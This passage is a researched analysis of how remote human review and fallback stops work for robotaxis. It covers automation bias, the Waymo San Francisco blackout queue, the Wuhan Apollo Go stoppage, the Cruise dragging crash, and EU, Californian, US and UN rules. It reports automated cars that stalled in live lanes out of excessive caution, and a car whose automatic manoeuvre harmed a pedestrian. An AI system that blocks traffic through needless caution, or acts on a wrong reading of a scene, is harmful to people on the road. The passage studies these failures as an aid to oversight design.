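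Ten seconds was enough for most drivers in the takeover studies, but not for the slowest in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment. For drivers who take longer, the regulation requires the car to stop itself. A time limit for remote review should be based on slow answers rather than average ones.

### Why frequent requests can weaken review

If a cautious designer has the car request confirmation whenever there is any doubt, many of the requests will be about easy cases. Reviewing so many easy cases can make people worse at spotting the rare dangerous one.

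In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures of objects. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. When tools were rare, people got used to finding nothing and stopped searching too early.

Average accuracy doesn't show this problem clearly. If 1% of pictures contain a target, someone who misses 30% of the targets and makes no other mistakes is still right 99.7% of the time. A company that audits a random sample of answers could conclude that its reviewers are excellent even though they miss 30% of the cases that review is meant to catch. It should measure the miss rate separately.

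Repetition also makes people less likely to act on a message. *Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue* (Ancker et al., 2017) found that 112 clinicians became 30% less likely to accept a computer reminder with each additional one during the same patient visit. This was not a controlled experiment, and the clinicians may have had good reasons to ignore some of the reminders. Operators in industrial control rooms have a similar problem with alarms.

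Waymo's cars sometimes ask for help even when they can proceed confidently, which the company calls a "helpful safety redundancy". The cars also resolve many other requests before an assistant answers. Assistants therefore probably get many questions where their answer makes no difference, and the redundancy helps only if they still consider each new question carefully.

Working conditions may also affect how well reviewers perform. Aurora's remote staff work 12-hour shifts, with lunch and other breaks. May Mobility's staff work shifts of less than eight hours and take a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. Neither company gave error rates, so outsiders can't tell how much difference the breaks make.

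People also tend to adopt the machine's interpretation. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 breast scans, each with a category that the radiologists believed an AI system had suggested. Twelve of the suggestions were deliberately wrong.

| Experience of radiologist | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
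|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group was wrong more often than right after a bad suggestion. Remote supervisors are in a similar position when they have to accept or reject a car's proposed manoeuvre, as in the German procedure that Kröger and Brettin describe. Designers could have supervisors report what they see before showing them the car's proposal. That would take longer, so it suits a car waiting safely behind the line better than one blocking a junction.

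The mistake in Austin doesn't fit this pattern well. The car's question mentioned a school bus with active signals, so a reviewer who just went along with the wording would presumably have said "Yes".

A machine's requests also affect what people miss. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight. Students without a computer aid responded correctly to 97% of a set of important events, compared with 59% for students whose usually reliable aid gave no alert for those events. Waymo's assistants don't watch the cars between requests, so they can't be expected to catch a danger that doesn't trigger a request.

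Even an attentive reviewer can misjudge a scene when given too little context. A single picture of a flashing traffic light or a school bus may catch the lamps while they are dark. A clip of the previous ten seconds would show the bus's lamps flashing, its stop arms coming out and the children at the kerb. The reviewer should also be able to answer "I can't tell", and the car should treat that as a reason to stay put or find a better view.

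Airports partly solve the problem of rare targets with X-ray machines that insert pictures of fictitious weapons among the real bags. This makes targets more common and lets airports measure how many each screener misses. A robotaxi company could mix recorded school bus scenes into its assistants' work, as long as the exercises didn't delay real requests.

### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and interrupt the system so that it stops in a safe state. Providers must also enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

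The EU postponed these duties in 2026. Article 14 now applies from 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026, to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include safety components in road traffic management and in the supply of water, gas and electricity. For AI used as a safety component in products such as lifts and medical devices, the date moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

Most of the Act does not apply directly to driverless cars. They fall under the EU's vehicle approval rules, and the European Commission must take the Act's oversight requirements into account when it adds to those rules.

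Article 14 sets no maximum response time or error rate, and awareness of automation bias may not be enough to prevent it. The article's most concrete requirement is that when a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other biometric data, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions.

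## What happens when a whole fleet asks for review at once?

Even an accurate reviewer can't help a car while its request waits in a queue. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and within a few hours hundreds of Waymo's robotaxis had come to dead traffic lights. The cars could treat each junction as an all-way stop, and usually did, but some first requested confirmation from a remote assistant. By evening, the requests were arriving faster than the assistants could answer them.

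### The evening of 20 December

The most detailed account is Waymo (2026), a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, one of the two state agencies that regulate robotaxi services.

- **Noon:** The first traffic lights fail. For about five hours, Waymo's cars cross dark junctions without notable trouble.
- **About 3 p.m.:** Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own facilities have lost power.
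- **About 5 p.m.:** Requests for confirmation rise far above their usual level and answers take longer. Some cars stand at dark junctions while they wait.
- **About 5:55 p.m.:** Waymo suspends the service and tries to park the cars or bring them back to the depot.
- **The next day:** Service resumes, except in areas that still have no power.

It isn't entirely clear why the cars stopped coping after five hours. Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, told the city's supervisors in March 2026 that the scale of the blackout and the cars' caution at dark signals had together overloaded the assistants, The Voice of San Francisco reported. The sun also set shortly before five, which may have made unlit signals harder for the cameras to recognise, but that is a guess.

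Reports of the evening often give the number of stops as the number of cars. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) refers to more than 1,500 confused robotaxis, and the city's transport authority, SFCTA, also wrote that over 1,500 had stalled. According to Waymo's filing, only 829 of its vehicles spent any time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. These made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, an average of almost two per car. Three weeks before the filing, the company had refused to tell the commission how many robotaxis had stalled, citing trade secrets (Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*).

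The 1,593 stops are only a rough measure of the disruption. California counts a "stoppage event" when a car stands for at least 120 seconds and cannot proceed without outside help. Waymo points out that some of these stops had ordinary causes, such as a traffic jam, and that confirming whether a car needed help would require checking each case. But the count leaves out shorter stops, and a two-minute lane blockage counts the same as an hour-long one. Waymo declined to tell the supervisors how long its cars had obstructed traffic.

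The sources also differ slightly on how many cars people had to retrieve. A Waymo spokesperson told KQED that the company knew of 62 retrievals by its own roadside staff or tow trucks, while SFCTA counted at least 63. Waymo reported in its filing that over 96% of stops ended with the car driving on, which leaves at most 63 that did not and so fits either number. The difference may come from how each source counted two cars that firefighters or police moved themselves.

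Most of the crossings went well. By Waymo's count, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. Even if all 1,593 stops had happened at dark signals, there would have been more than four crossings for each stop.

SFCTA reports that at least three stopped Waymos interfered with the emergency services. They delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout. The city's dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. Mayor Daniel Lurie got through quickly, but only by contacting the company's executives directly.

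### How a small excess becomes a long wait

Waymo has not published how many requests arrived each minute or how long the answers took, so these numbers are illustrative. Suppose 70 assistants each need 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 140 a minute. If 130 requests arrive each minute, nearly every car gets a prompt answer. If 170 arrive, the queue grows by 30 cars a minute, and after 20 minutes 600 cars are waiting. The last of them will wait a little over four minutes (600 / 140), although requests exceed what the assistants can handle by only 21%.

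The queue also remains after the surge ends. If requests fall to 100 a minute, the assistants reduce the backlog by 40 a minute and clear it in another 15 minutes.

Slower answers have the same effect as extra requests. A junction full of stuck cars is probably harder to assess than an empty one. If the average answer takes 45 seconds instead of 30, the 70 assistants can answer only 93 requests a minute, and the queue will grow even at 130 requests a minute.

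Each request delays every car behind it in the queue, much as the warehouse robot delays others when it blocks an aisle to scan a pallet. In the illustration, one request uses about 0.43 seconds of the whole team's capacity. If it comes at the start of the surge, it delays about 3,400 later requests by that amount, which adds up to 24 minutes of waiting. The car that made the request waits only 30 seconds. A car programmed to consider only its own wait will therefore ask for review too often during a surge.

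The illustration exaggerates how long the queue can get. A waiting car can't ask about the next junction, so the queue can't grow beyond the number of cars. If all 829 cars had asked at once, 70 assistants taking 30 seconds per answer would have cleared the queue in six minutes. Any much longer wait must have had another cause, such as slower answers, repeated requests, or assistants busy with cars in other cities.

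Shortly after the blackout, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith speculated in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that poor systems for sorting, queuing and reassigning requests might also have been a cause. He had seen companies in the industry use such systems and thought they could create "spiraling delays" beyond what a staff shortage would explain. He also noticed in the pictures that some robotaxis were blocking others, and an assistant who tells a blocked car to go achieves nothing until the car ahead moves.

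### Why averages don't warn of a shared cause

A company that plans its staffing from ordinary days can miss the danger of many cars asking for help at once. Suppose 800 cars each ask for help once every ten minutes on average, for unrelated reasons such as a badly parked van or a closed street. About 80 requests arrive in a typical minute, and the number exceeds 110 in fewer than one minute in a thousand. A team that can answer 140 requests a minute seems to have plenty of spare capacity.

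This calculation holds only if the requests are independent. When a blackout cuts power to hundreds of junctions, every car becomes more likely to ask for review at the same time. If each car asks every five minutes instead of every ten, 160 requests arrive in a typical minute until the power returns. A larger fleet evens out unrelated requests, because quiet cars offset busy ones, but it doesn't protect against a cause that the cars share.

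Waymo has about 3,000 vehicles across the country, KQED reports, or roughly 43 for each of the 70 or so remote assistants on duty at any time. That may be more than enough staff on a day when most cars need no help, but whether the team could cope with a blackout depends on how many cars might ask at once, how long each answer takes, and how many assistants are free.

Besides affecting the traffic lights, the blackout cut power at Waymo's own facilities, worsened the traffic that the cars had to get through, and gave the city's dispatchers more reason to call. According to SFCTA, Waymo said the surge in requests from its cars also slowed answers on the first-responder hotline.

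### Comparing the remedies

The table applies several remedies to the same illustration, with 170 requests a minute for 20 minutes and 70 assistants.

| Change | Cars waiting after 20 minutes |
|---|---|
| None | 600 |
| 15 more assistants from the start | 0 |
| 15 more assistants after ten minutes | 300 |
| Most urgent requests first | 600 |
| One answer serves two cars | 0 |
| One request in five becomes unnecessary | 0 |
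| Cars stop waiting after two minutes and use a fallback | 340, after another 260 have used the fallback |
| Half the cars park after ten minutes and stop asking | 0 |

Extra staff help most if they are already on duty when the surge begins, which means paying people who have little to do on ordinary days. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, an early version of a California bill would have required at least one remote assistant or driver for every three passenger vehicles. The legislature dropped that ratio. It would have required 277 people for the 829 cars in the blackout area, enough to answer a question from every car in about a minute and a half, and 1,000 people for a fleet of 3,000.

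Triage, which means answering the most urgent requests first, changes which cars wait but doesn't shorten the queue. A car blocking a fire engine should get an answer before one stopped at the kerb. To do this well, the software has to identify which car is blocking which, and Smith doubts that this is easy for a system that treats each car as independent.

A fleet can safely share an answer like "The signals at this junction are out", which is true for every car there until the power returns, but not "You can go now", which applies to one car at one moment. Sharing also spreads mistakes, so an error like the assistant's "No" in Austin could send a whole line of cars past a school bus instead of just one car.

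Regional context can make a request unnecessary, because a car that knows the whole district has lost power has less reason to ask whether a dark signal is really dead. Once assistants have confirmed fifty dead signals in a neighbourhood, they will almost certainly confirm the next one, so the value of information is low, and the answer takes longer to arrive as the queue grows. In the illustration, removing a fifth of the requests is enough to prevent the backlog. This approach requires someone to foresee the type of event and mark the right area. A signal inside the marked area may still work, or come back on, so a car that sees a lit lamp has to trust its cameras over the map.

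A time limit on waiting for review works even when nobody foresaw what caused the surge in requests. According to Waymo's filing, which mentions no such limit, its cars "wait until their requests are addressed". A car at a dark signal that gets no answer within 30 seconds could proceed as at an all-way stop if its sensors show a clear gap, but a car unsure about a school bus should stay where it is, however long the answer takes. The designer has to choose a fallback for each kind of question, and one that leaves the car standing in the same lane doesn't help anyone. According to Smith, a system arguably belongs at Level 3 if it simply pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not, because it depends on a person to get it out of trouble.

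Withdrawing cars early reduces the number that could request review, and it works best before the queue forms. But the cars still have to get off the road, and they may have passengers on board. On the way to a parking place or depot, they may meet more dark junctions and request more reviews.

For dead traffic lights, combining regional context with a time limit seems best. This prevents most unnecessary questions and keeps the remaining waits short, which leaves the assistants free for cars that really can't proceed. More staff would still help, since a storm or a crowd can produce hundreds of difficult questions with different answers.

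### What Waymo changed, and what its critics wanted

Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation checks during its early deployment "out of an abundance of caution", and that they had worked in smaller outages. It has since revised them, and it can now tell its cars when a region is blacked out. Jain told the supervisors that in such an outage, cars at dark traffic lights "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" (Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). Waymo also set up an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights, so its staff can respond sooner.

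These changes address the direct cause of the backlog. Whether they make the crossings riskier depends on how often the checks prevented a mistake, and Waymo has not published how often an assistant told a car to stay put. If assistants nearly always agreed with the car, the checks mainly added delay. KQED reports that the company described its 7,000 crossings as free of incidents, but assistants had checked some of them.

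Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon, told Fortune that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called the event an "operational management failure" because the company could not help so many cars at once, and he thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the cars began to have trouble. He also asked what would have happened in an earthquake. Missy Cummings of George Mason University concluded that the state needs rules on how companies use remote assistance (Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025)).

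The filing supports Koopman on timing, since almost an hour passed between the surge and the suspension. Waymo's Sam Cooper, who manages incident response, told the supervisors that the company did not immediately cancel trips and pause the service because it wanted passengers to reach their destinations. PG&E's estimates of when power would return had also been too optimistic. Still, Waymo could have stopped accepting new passengers while the existing trips finished. Koopman's distinction between software and management is less clear-cut than it sounds, because somebody also decided to program the cars to wait indefinitely for an answer.

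San Francisco can't regulate robotaxis itself, so the hearing mostly produced requests. The fire and emergency departments wanted Waymo to connect its software to their "avoid the area" notices, which would keep cars away from emergency scenes. Cooper would not commit to that. Supervisor Bilal Mahmood wanted many more staff in emergencies, but Cooper could not say how many more there would be. Officials also objected to having firefighters and police act as roadside assistance, and Waymo's representatives acknowledged the problem.

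KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* quotes Cooper on Waymo's communication with the city: "Absolutely we did not perform well." About a month earlier, Waymo had told the state commission that the event raised no safety or reliability issues that the commission's new rules needed to address.

### California's 30-second rule

California had already addressed part of this problem in Assembly Bill 1777, a 2024 law that requires companies to run an emergency telephone line whenever their driverless cars are on public roads. According to FindLaw's text of the law, a remote human operator must answer within 30 seconds and know the situation of all the company's cars on the road. The operator must also be able to immobilise the car, let an emergency official move it, or make it move as the official directs. These duties took effect on 1 July 2026.

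The same section of the Vehicle Code, reprinted in GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026), requires each robotaxi to have a two-way voice device, with the same 30-second limit. It also gives the city much of what Cooper would not promise. Emergency officials can message a company to keep its cars out of an area, and the company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid it.

The dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. AB 1777 now requires companies to answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds, but it sets no limit for requests from the cars themselves. A company could meet that requirement while hundreds of its cars wait for an assistant. Even a quick answer doesn't guarantee that a car will move quickly, particularly if other stuck cars surround it.

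A company must certify full compliance before the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) will renew or expand its permit, but there is little public evidence on whether companies comply. Neither the DMV nor Waymo appears to have published how often operators pick up within 30 seconds.

### Later stoppages

On 4 July 2026, three days after the rule took effect, dozens of Waymos got stuck in traffic leaving a fireworks display at the Golden Gate Bridge, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Waymo blamed extreme congestion. Some cars stood for so long that their batteries ran out and tow trucks had to remove them, according to KQED's *‘Waymo’ Coordination Needed* (2026). Like the hovering drone that no longer has enough charge to fly home, these cars had used up their slack.

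Many people in the area lost mobile phone service that night. Koopman told ABC7 that a car without a connection can't get help, and that even with one, a few dozen assistants can't free a hundred cars at once. Public accounts don't establish whether the Waymos lost their connections or how quickly the company answered emergency calls. Marking a blackout on the map would not have helped, because the problem was the crowd and the traffic.

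On 18 November 2026, several robotaxis caused traffic jams in San Francisco when they could not get through flooded streets, and Waymo paused its service there (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). The company had sometimes acted sooner. Five days after the blackout, it suspended Bay Area service because of a flash flood warning, according to KTVU's *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather*. An official warning gives a company a clear reason to withdraw its cars, but a traffic jam or a slow rise in requests comes without one, so the company has to set its own threshold.

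California's next law, Senate Bill 1246, goes further. Governor Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect in July 2028. Companies will need enough communications capacity for the largest number of remote sessions they expect at one time, and enough staff to respond "immediately" to every request for support. If a fleetwide failure may create a traffic hazard or hinder emergency services, they must also tell the affected cities straight away where their cars are. If a car obstructs an emergency operation for more than 30 minutes after an official asks for a technician, a court can fine the company up to $10,000.

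An earlier draft of California's SB 1246 counted almost any event that could affect several cars as a fleetwide emergency. The California Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance warned in *SB 1246* (2026) that this could flood officials with notices about minor incidents. The final version covers only failures in shared systems that are likely to immobilise "a substantial number" of cars within one local area. The Reason Foundation opposed the bill in *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization*, arguing that its rigid mandates would disrupt the DMV's work on AB 1777.

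The new law lets each company estimate its own peak demand. A company that assumes that cars request help independently of one another could plan for far too few sessions and still believe it complies. From 2028, companies must give the DMV quarterly records of how they handled fleetwide failures and requests from emergency officials. The DMV must publish summaries, which should make such mistakes easier to spot. The staffing duty has an exception for telecommunications failures outside the company's direct control. Assistants can't help during such a failure, however many there are, so each car has to rely on its onboard fallback.

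## When is stopping itself dangerous?

A robotaxi that loses contact with its remote assistants must choose where to stop on its own. It can stop in its lane, pull onto the shoulder, or turn off into a side street or car park. Any of these may count as a minimal risk condition, although a car stopped in the fast lane of a motorway is in far more danger than one in a parking bay.

In January 2020, the British standards body BSI defined a minimal risk condition as a state in which "the likelihood of a collision is minimised". By June, BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2020) required only a reduced risk of a crash, as California's definition does. The first wording seems to rule out stopping in a lane when a safer place is within reach, but the second doesn't. An essay from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) calls the term ambiguous and mentions an older proposal to define it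 through a hierarchy of stopping conditions.

### Ranking the places to stop

To build such a hierarchy, a planner can add the risk of reaching each place to the risk of remaining there. If the car will stand for T minutes, the total is

R = R_reach + r × T

where r is the risk added by each minute of standing. The table uses made-up figures for a busy motorway, in serious crashes per million stops.

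| Place | Getting there | Each minute there | Total for 2 minutes | Total for 10 minutes | Total for 100 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the lane | 2 | 3 | 8 | 32 | 302 |
| On the shoulder | 10 | 0.5 | 11 | 15 | 60 |
| Car park beyond the next exit | 25 | 0.02 | 25 | 25 | 27 |

The lane is best for stops of up to about three minutes, the shoulder for those of up to about half an hour, and the car park for longer ones.

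The car can seldom predict how long it will be stopped. Suppose nine stops in ten last one minute because the fault clears, and the tenth lasts 100 minutes. The average stop is 10.9 minutes, which gives a total of about 35 for the lane and 15 for the shoulder. Stopping on the shoulder is therefore the better default, even though stopping in the lane would be better in nine cases out of ten.

A car that can still drive could also stop in the lane, wait one minute, and pull over only if the fault persists. Even if starting from a standstill triples the risk of driving to the shoulder, from 10 to 30, the total risk of this plan is about 13. But the fault may get worse during that minute and leave the car unable to move. Somebody may also have ended up in front of the car or beneath it.

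The fault can change the ranking. If the car has lost the camera on its right side, moving to the shoulder might carry a risk of 60 instead of 10. Stopping in the lane is then better than moving to the shoulder for any stop shorter than 23 minutes.

The danger of stopping also depends on traffic speed. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019), an industry paper, gives heavy, slow-moving traffic as an example of when stopping in the path of travel may be the preferred action or the only possible one. At walking pace, drivers behind the car can stop easily, and a car with a fault may struggle to cross a packed lane.

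### The Wuhan stoppage

On the evening of 31 March 2026, many Apollo Go robotaxis, run by the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped in the middle of roads in Wuhan. A traffic police officer put the number at 100 or more, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m. and sent officers, who were joined by transport officials and Apollo Go staff, according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Police reported no injuries, but videos posted online showed other vehicles rear-ending some of the stopped cars.

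*Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) has the fullest account from a passenger. Lu Guanggu's car stopped abruptly on an elevated section of the city's Third Ring Road. Customer service didn't answer his calls, and the app still showed the trip as active. After about half an hour, a recorded message in the car gave a "network issue" as the cause. Lu could open the doors, but stayed inside because heavy traffic was passing close by. The journey, which normally takes 20 minutes, took almost two hours.

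Lu said his car left the main carriageway only after the in-car SOS system responded. So the car could apparently still drive, and could have stopped somewhere other than the traffic lane. If the same was true of the other cars, a different default would have moved many of them out of traffic without any repair.

Wuhan police attributed the stoppage to a suspected system failure, and the cause was still under investigation when Reuters reported on 1 April. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that a breakdown in communication between the cars and Baidu's central system was more likely than a fault in the driving software, because so many cars stopped at the same time. The recorded message fits this explanation, but Zhu had not investigated the cars.

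A lost connection could explain why the cars stopped together, but it doesn't justify stopping in a traffic lane. A Level 4 car is supposed to reach a minimal risk condition without outside help, and Zhu thought the cars should ideally have pulled over to the roadside. A lost connection also makes a long wait more likely, since staff may have to travel to the car. When a hundred cars stop at once, some will wait much longer than a single broken-down car would. In the motorway example, a planner that predicts a two-minute stop chooses the lane, but if the stop lasts 100 minutes, the risk is about eleven times what it would have been in the car park.

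China published a mandatory national standard for Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles on 30 July 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. It applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later. If the person in a Level 3 car doesn't take over when asked, the car must be able to change lanes as it comes to a stop, which it needs to do to get out of fast traffic. China's representative had already described a national regulation of this kind at a UN meeting in January, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), so the standard was not simply a response to Wuhan.

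### When pulling over is worse

Pulling over caused severe harm in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a woman who was crossing the road at Fifth and Market Streets and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked but hit her too, and stopped with her underneath. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres), reaching 7.7 miles per hour.

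The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated for the two companies and published its report in January 2024, with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Exponent found that the car had detected a collision but misclassified it as a side impact. The software responded to side impacts by moving the car out of the lane. A camera on the car's left side captured the woman's feet and lower legs throughout, but the software didn't classify or track them as part of a person.

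The car stopped the second time because its software diagnosed a failed wheel-speed sensor, not because it had recognised its mistake. Its left rear wheel was spinning on the woman's leg, at a different speed from the other wheels. If it had not stopped then, the car could have gone as far as 100 feet, according to Quinn Emanuel's report. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known there had been some kind of impact and would not have driven on without checking.

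After analysing the reports, Philip Koopman argued in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) that the car lacked an accurate picture of the scene after the collision, and that its overly aggressive automatic response made a bad situation worse. He also considered the usual minimal-risk-condition strategy inadequate for complex situations like this one. A car's sensors may show an empty path to the kerb while the person it has just hit lies outside their field of view.

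The motorway figures give a rough threshold for moving the car. Stopping for ten minutes on the shoulder instead of in the lane reduces the risk by 17 serious crashes per million stops. If driving over a trapped person counts as one serious crash, the benefit disappears when the probability that somebody is under the car exceeds 17 in a million, or about one in 59,000. After an unexplained impact near a pedestrian, a camera image of the road ahead cannot show that the probability is that low, so the car should stay where it is until somebody has looked underneath.

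In November 2023, Cruise recalled 950 cars to update their software so that they would stay still after a similar collision. The company estimated that, without the update, a comparable crash with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Ordinary test driving can't reliably reveal such rare events, so engineers have to look for them by working out who or what could end up under or beside the car after each type of collision.

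In Wuhan the cars stayed in traffic although at least one of them could apparently have left it, and in San Francisco the car moved when it should have stayed. A rule to always stay put or always leave traffic would have prevented one of these failures and made the other more likely. The choice should instead depend on what has just happened. After a lost connection with no sign of an impact, the car should normally look for a place to stop outside traffic. After a collision that may have involved a person, it should stay put unless remaining there poses an immediate and greater danger, such as an approaching train at a railway crossing.

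### Getting out of the way of emergency services

A crash-risk calculation leaves out the people whom a stopped car delays. The planner can include them by adding a term b for the harm that each minute of obstruction does to others:

R = R_reach + (r + b) × T

On an empty street, b is close to zero. If a fire engine arrives behind the car, b may become the largest term, so the car must keep updating its ranking of stopping places as conditions around it change. During the San Francisco blackout, for example, stopped robotaxis held up an ambulance and blocked firefighters.

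On 8 July 2026, NHTSA (2026), the US road safety regulator, wrote to developers of driverless cars about "a clear pattern" of interference with police and other first responders. Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, listed cars that had blocked ambulances and firefighters, driven into active emergency scenes, or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. Ranking stopping places can help with only some of these failures, because a car must first recognise an emergency scene.

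Morrison rejected the idea that these were rare "edge cases" and called the inability to handle them a functional insufficiency. In safety engineering, that term means a system can be dangerous even when every part works as designed, because the design is inadequate. In the letter, Morrison therefore treats a working car that parks in front of an ambulance as a safety problem, and warns that NHTSA will use its enforcement powers against developers that leave significant safety concerns unresolved.

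The letter summoned developers to meetings by the end of July to present their solutions, but set no technical standard, such as how quickly a car must clear a lane. NHTSA wrote in *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers* that it had begun drafting its first major safety guidance for AV developers since 2017.

On 31 July, NHTSA asked for comments on the topics for this voluntary guidance, which include emergency responders, remote assistance and behaviour after a crash, according to a summary on GlobalAutoRegs. The comment period runs until 31 July 2027 and may be extended. NHTSA plans to release drafts chapter by chapter, so the chapter on emergency responders could appear before the rest.

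Getting out of the way can conflict with the lesson of the Cruise crash, that a car's software should keep it still after it has hit someone. A firefighter may want the car to move. The firefighter can look under the car, so the software should act more readily on that instruction than on its own estimate that the path is clear.

### What UN Regulation 185 requires

The UN's forum for vehicle rules voted in June 2026 for UN Regulation 185 on automated driving, which deals with some of these choices. According to the UN's formal notice, governments have six months from 30 July to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will count as legally adopted and enter into force in late January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* had earlier expected it to take effect in about a month.

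The forum prepared a parallel text, Global Technical Regulation 26, for countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that this text does not automatically change American law. The draft text contained no numerical performance limits. Manufacturers instead have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk.

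Regulation 185 sets out when a vehicle must reach a mitigated risk condition, but not how it must get there or where it must end up, according to the draft guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*. Under this guidance, the vehicle should be fully stopped with the parking brake on, possibly with its hazard lights flashing. Possible outcomes include stopping in the lane, stopping on the shoulder, leaving the motorway and driving to the nearest parking space.

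That doesn't make all four equally acceptable in every situation. According to a paper from the vehicle engineering body SAE, summarised in SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), a vehicle that has left the conditions it was designed for must aim to stop in a safe location and obey traffic rules, whether or not it relies on a person inside to take over. SAE was correcting a draft that had suggested a lower standard for vehicles without such a person. The manufacturer still has to decide what "safe" means on a particular road and defend its choice. A ranking like the one for the motorway, but with measured risks instead of invented ones, would be useful evidence.

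The rules are more specific about collisions. The draft global text required a vehicle to remain stationary after a crash unless a "road safety agent", such as a police officer, directs it to move. That rule would have kept the Cruise car where it was. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents car makers, objected that the rule seems to be based on the assumption that help will arrive immediately, although response times vary widely across the United States. The objection is strongest when a car has hit a deer on an unlit motorway and is stopped in the path of lorries.

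A proposal for the guidance, summarised on GlobalAutoRegs, makes some allowance for this. It refers to an exception for cases in which someone needs to move the vehicle before anyone can verify that its driving system still works. An appropriate user could take control, or a road safety agent could drive it manually. The exception helps only when somebody is present, so an empty car on the unlit motorway would still have to wait.

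The guidance also covers instructions to vehicles that have not crashed. In a British proposal summarised on GlobalAutoRegs, examples include pulling over, giving way, avoiding a particular road and moving out of the way. Officials may give these instructions through lights, sirens, spoken messages or written signs. The manufacturer can rely on a remote person to carry them out, but in an event like the one in Wuhan, this would fail if the connection were lost.

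The regulation may also need a clearer rule for when a person inside the car doesn't respond in time. In September 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed an amendment that would require cars relying on an occupant to fall back to a mitigated risk condition if there is too little time for a handover or the handover can't be completed. They wanted to avoid giving control to somebody who is unprepared and can't drive safely.

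### Does an unsafe stop have to be reported?

SAE noticed that the draft had a reporting gap for stops in unsafe places. The same gap applies to conflicts with other traffic on the way to the stop. SAE appears to have been justifying its wording for the reporting guidance, not calling for a stricter rule.

The later drafting papers support SAE's reading. In July 2026, the group working on the guidance added a failure to reach a safe state in the way the manufacturer's safety case describes, but removed the passages about the chosen stopping place. It postponed the question of what to do when the stopping place may have contributed to a collision before the vehicle moved again. So if a manufacturer's safety case allows stopping in a lane, stopping there would not by itself count as a failure.

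Some of the resulting crashes should still be reported, because the draft global text has separate thresholds for collisions, including a need for medical attention and damage that requires a tow truck. A serious rear-end collision with a stopped robotaxi would probably meet one of them. The gap mainly concerns near misses, blocked lanes and passengers too frightened to get out. These are much more common than serious crashes and could reveal a bad default before anyone is hurt. In Wuhan, where police reported no injuries, most of the hundred or so stops might have gone unreported under a rule of this kind.

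A Canadian proposal from September would replace "end states" with "possible vehicle resting positions" and require the system to select a mitigated risk condition as well as attempt to reach it. That would make the choice of place explicit, so an approval authority could examine it. Britain has asked for further work on how to assess the risk of these stops and what manufacturers should report afterwards. It has also suggested requirements for vehicles that don't receive the remote support they expect. A new UN working group is due to meet in The Hague from 7 December 2026, but its deadline for draft amendments is January 2029.

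### When a drone loses its link

A drone that loses the radio link to its pilot cannot pull over as a car can. It can usually hover, land where it is, return to its starting point or continue its mission, but which of these is safe can change within minutes.

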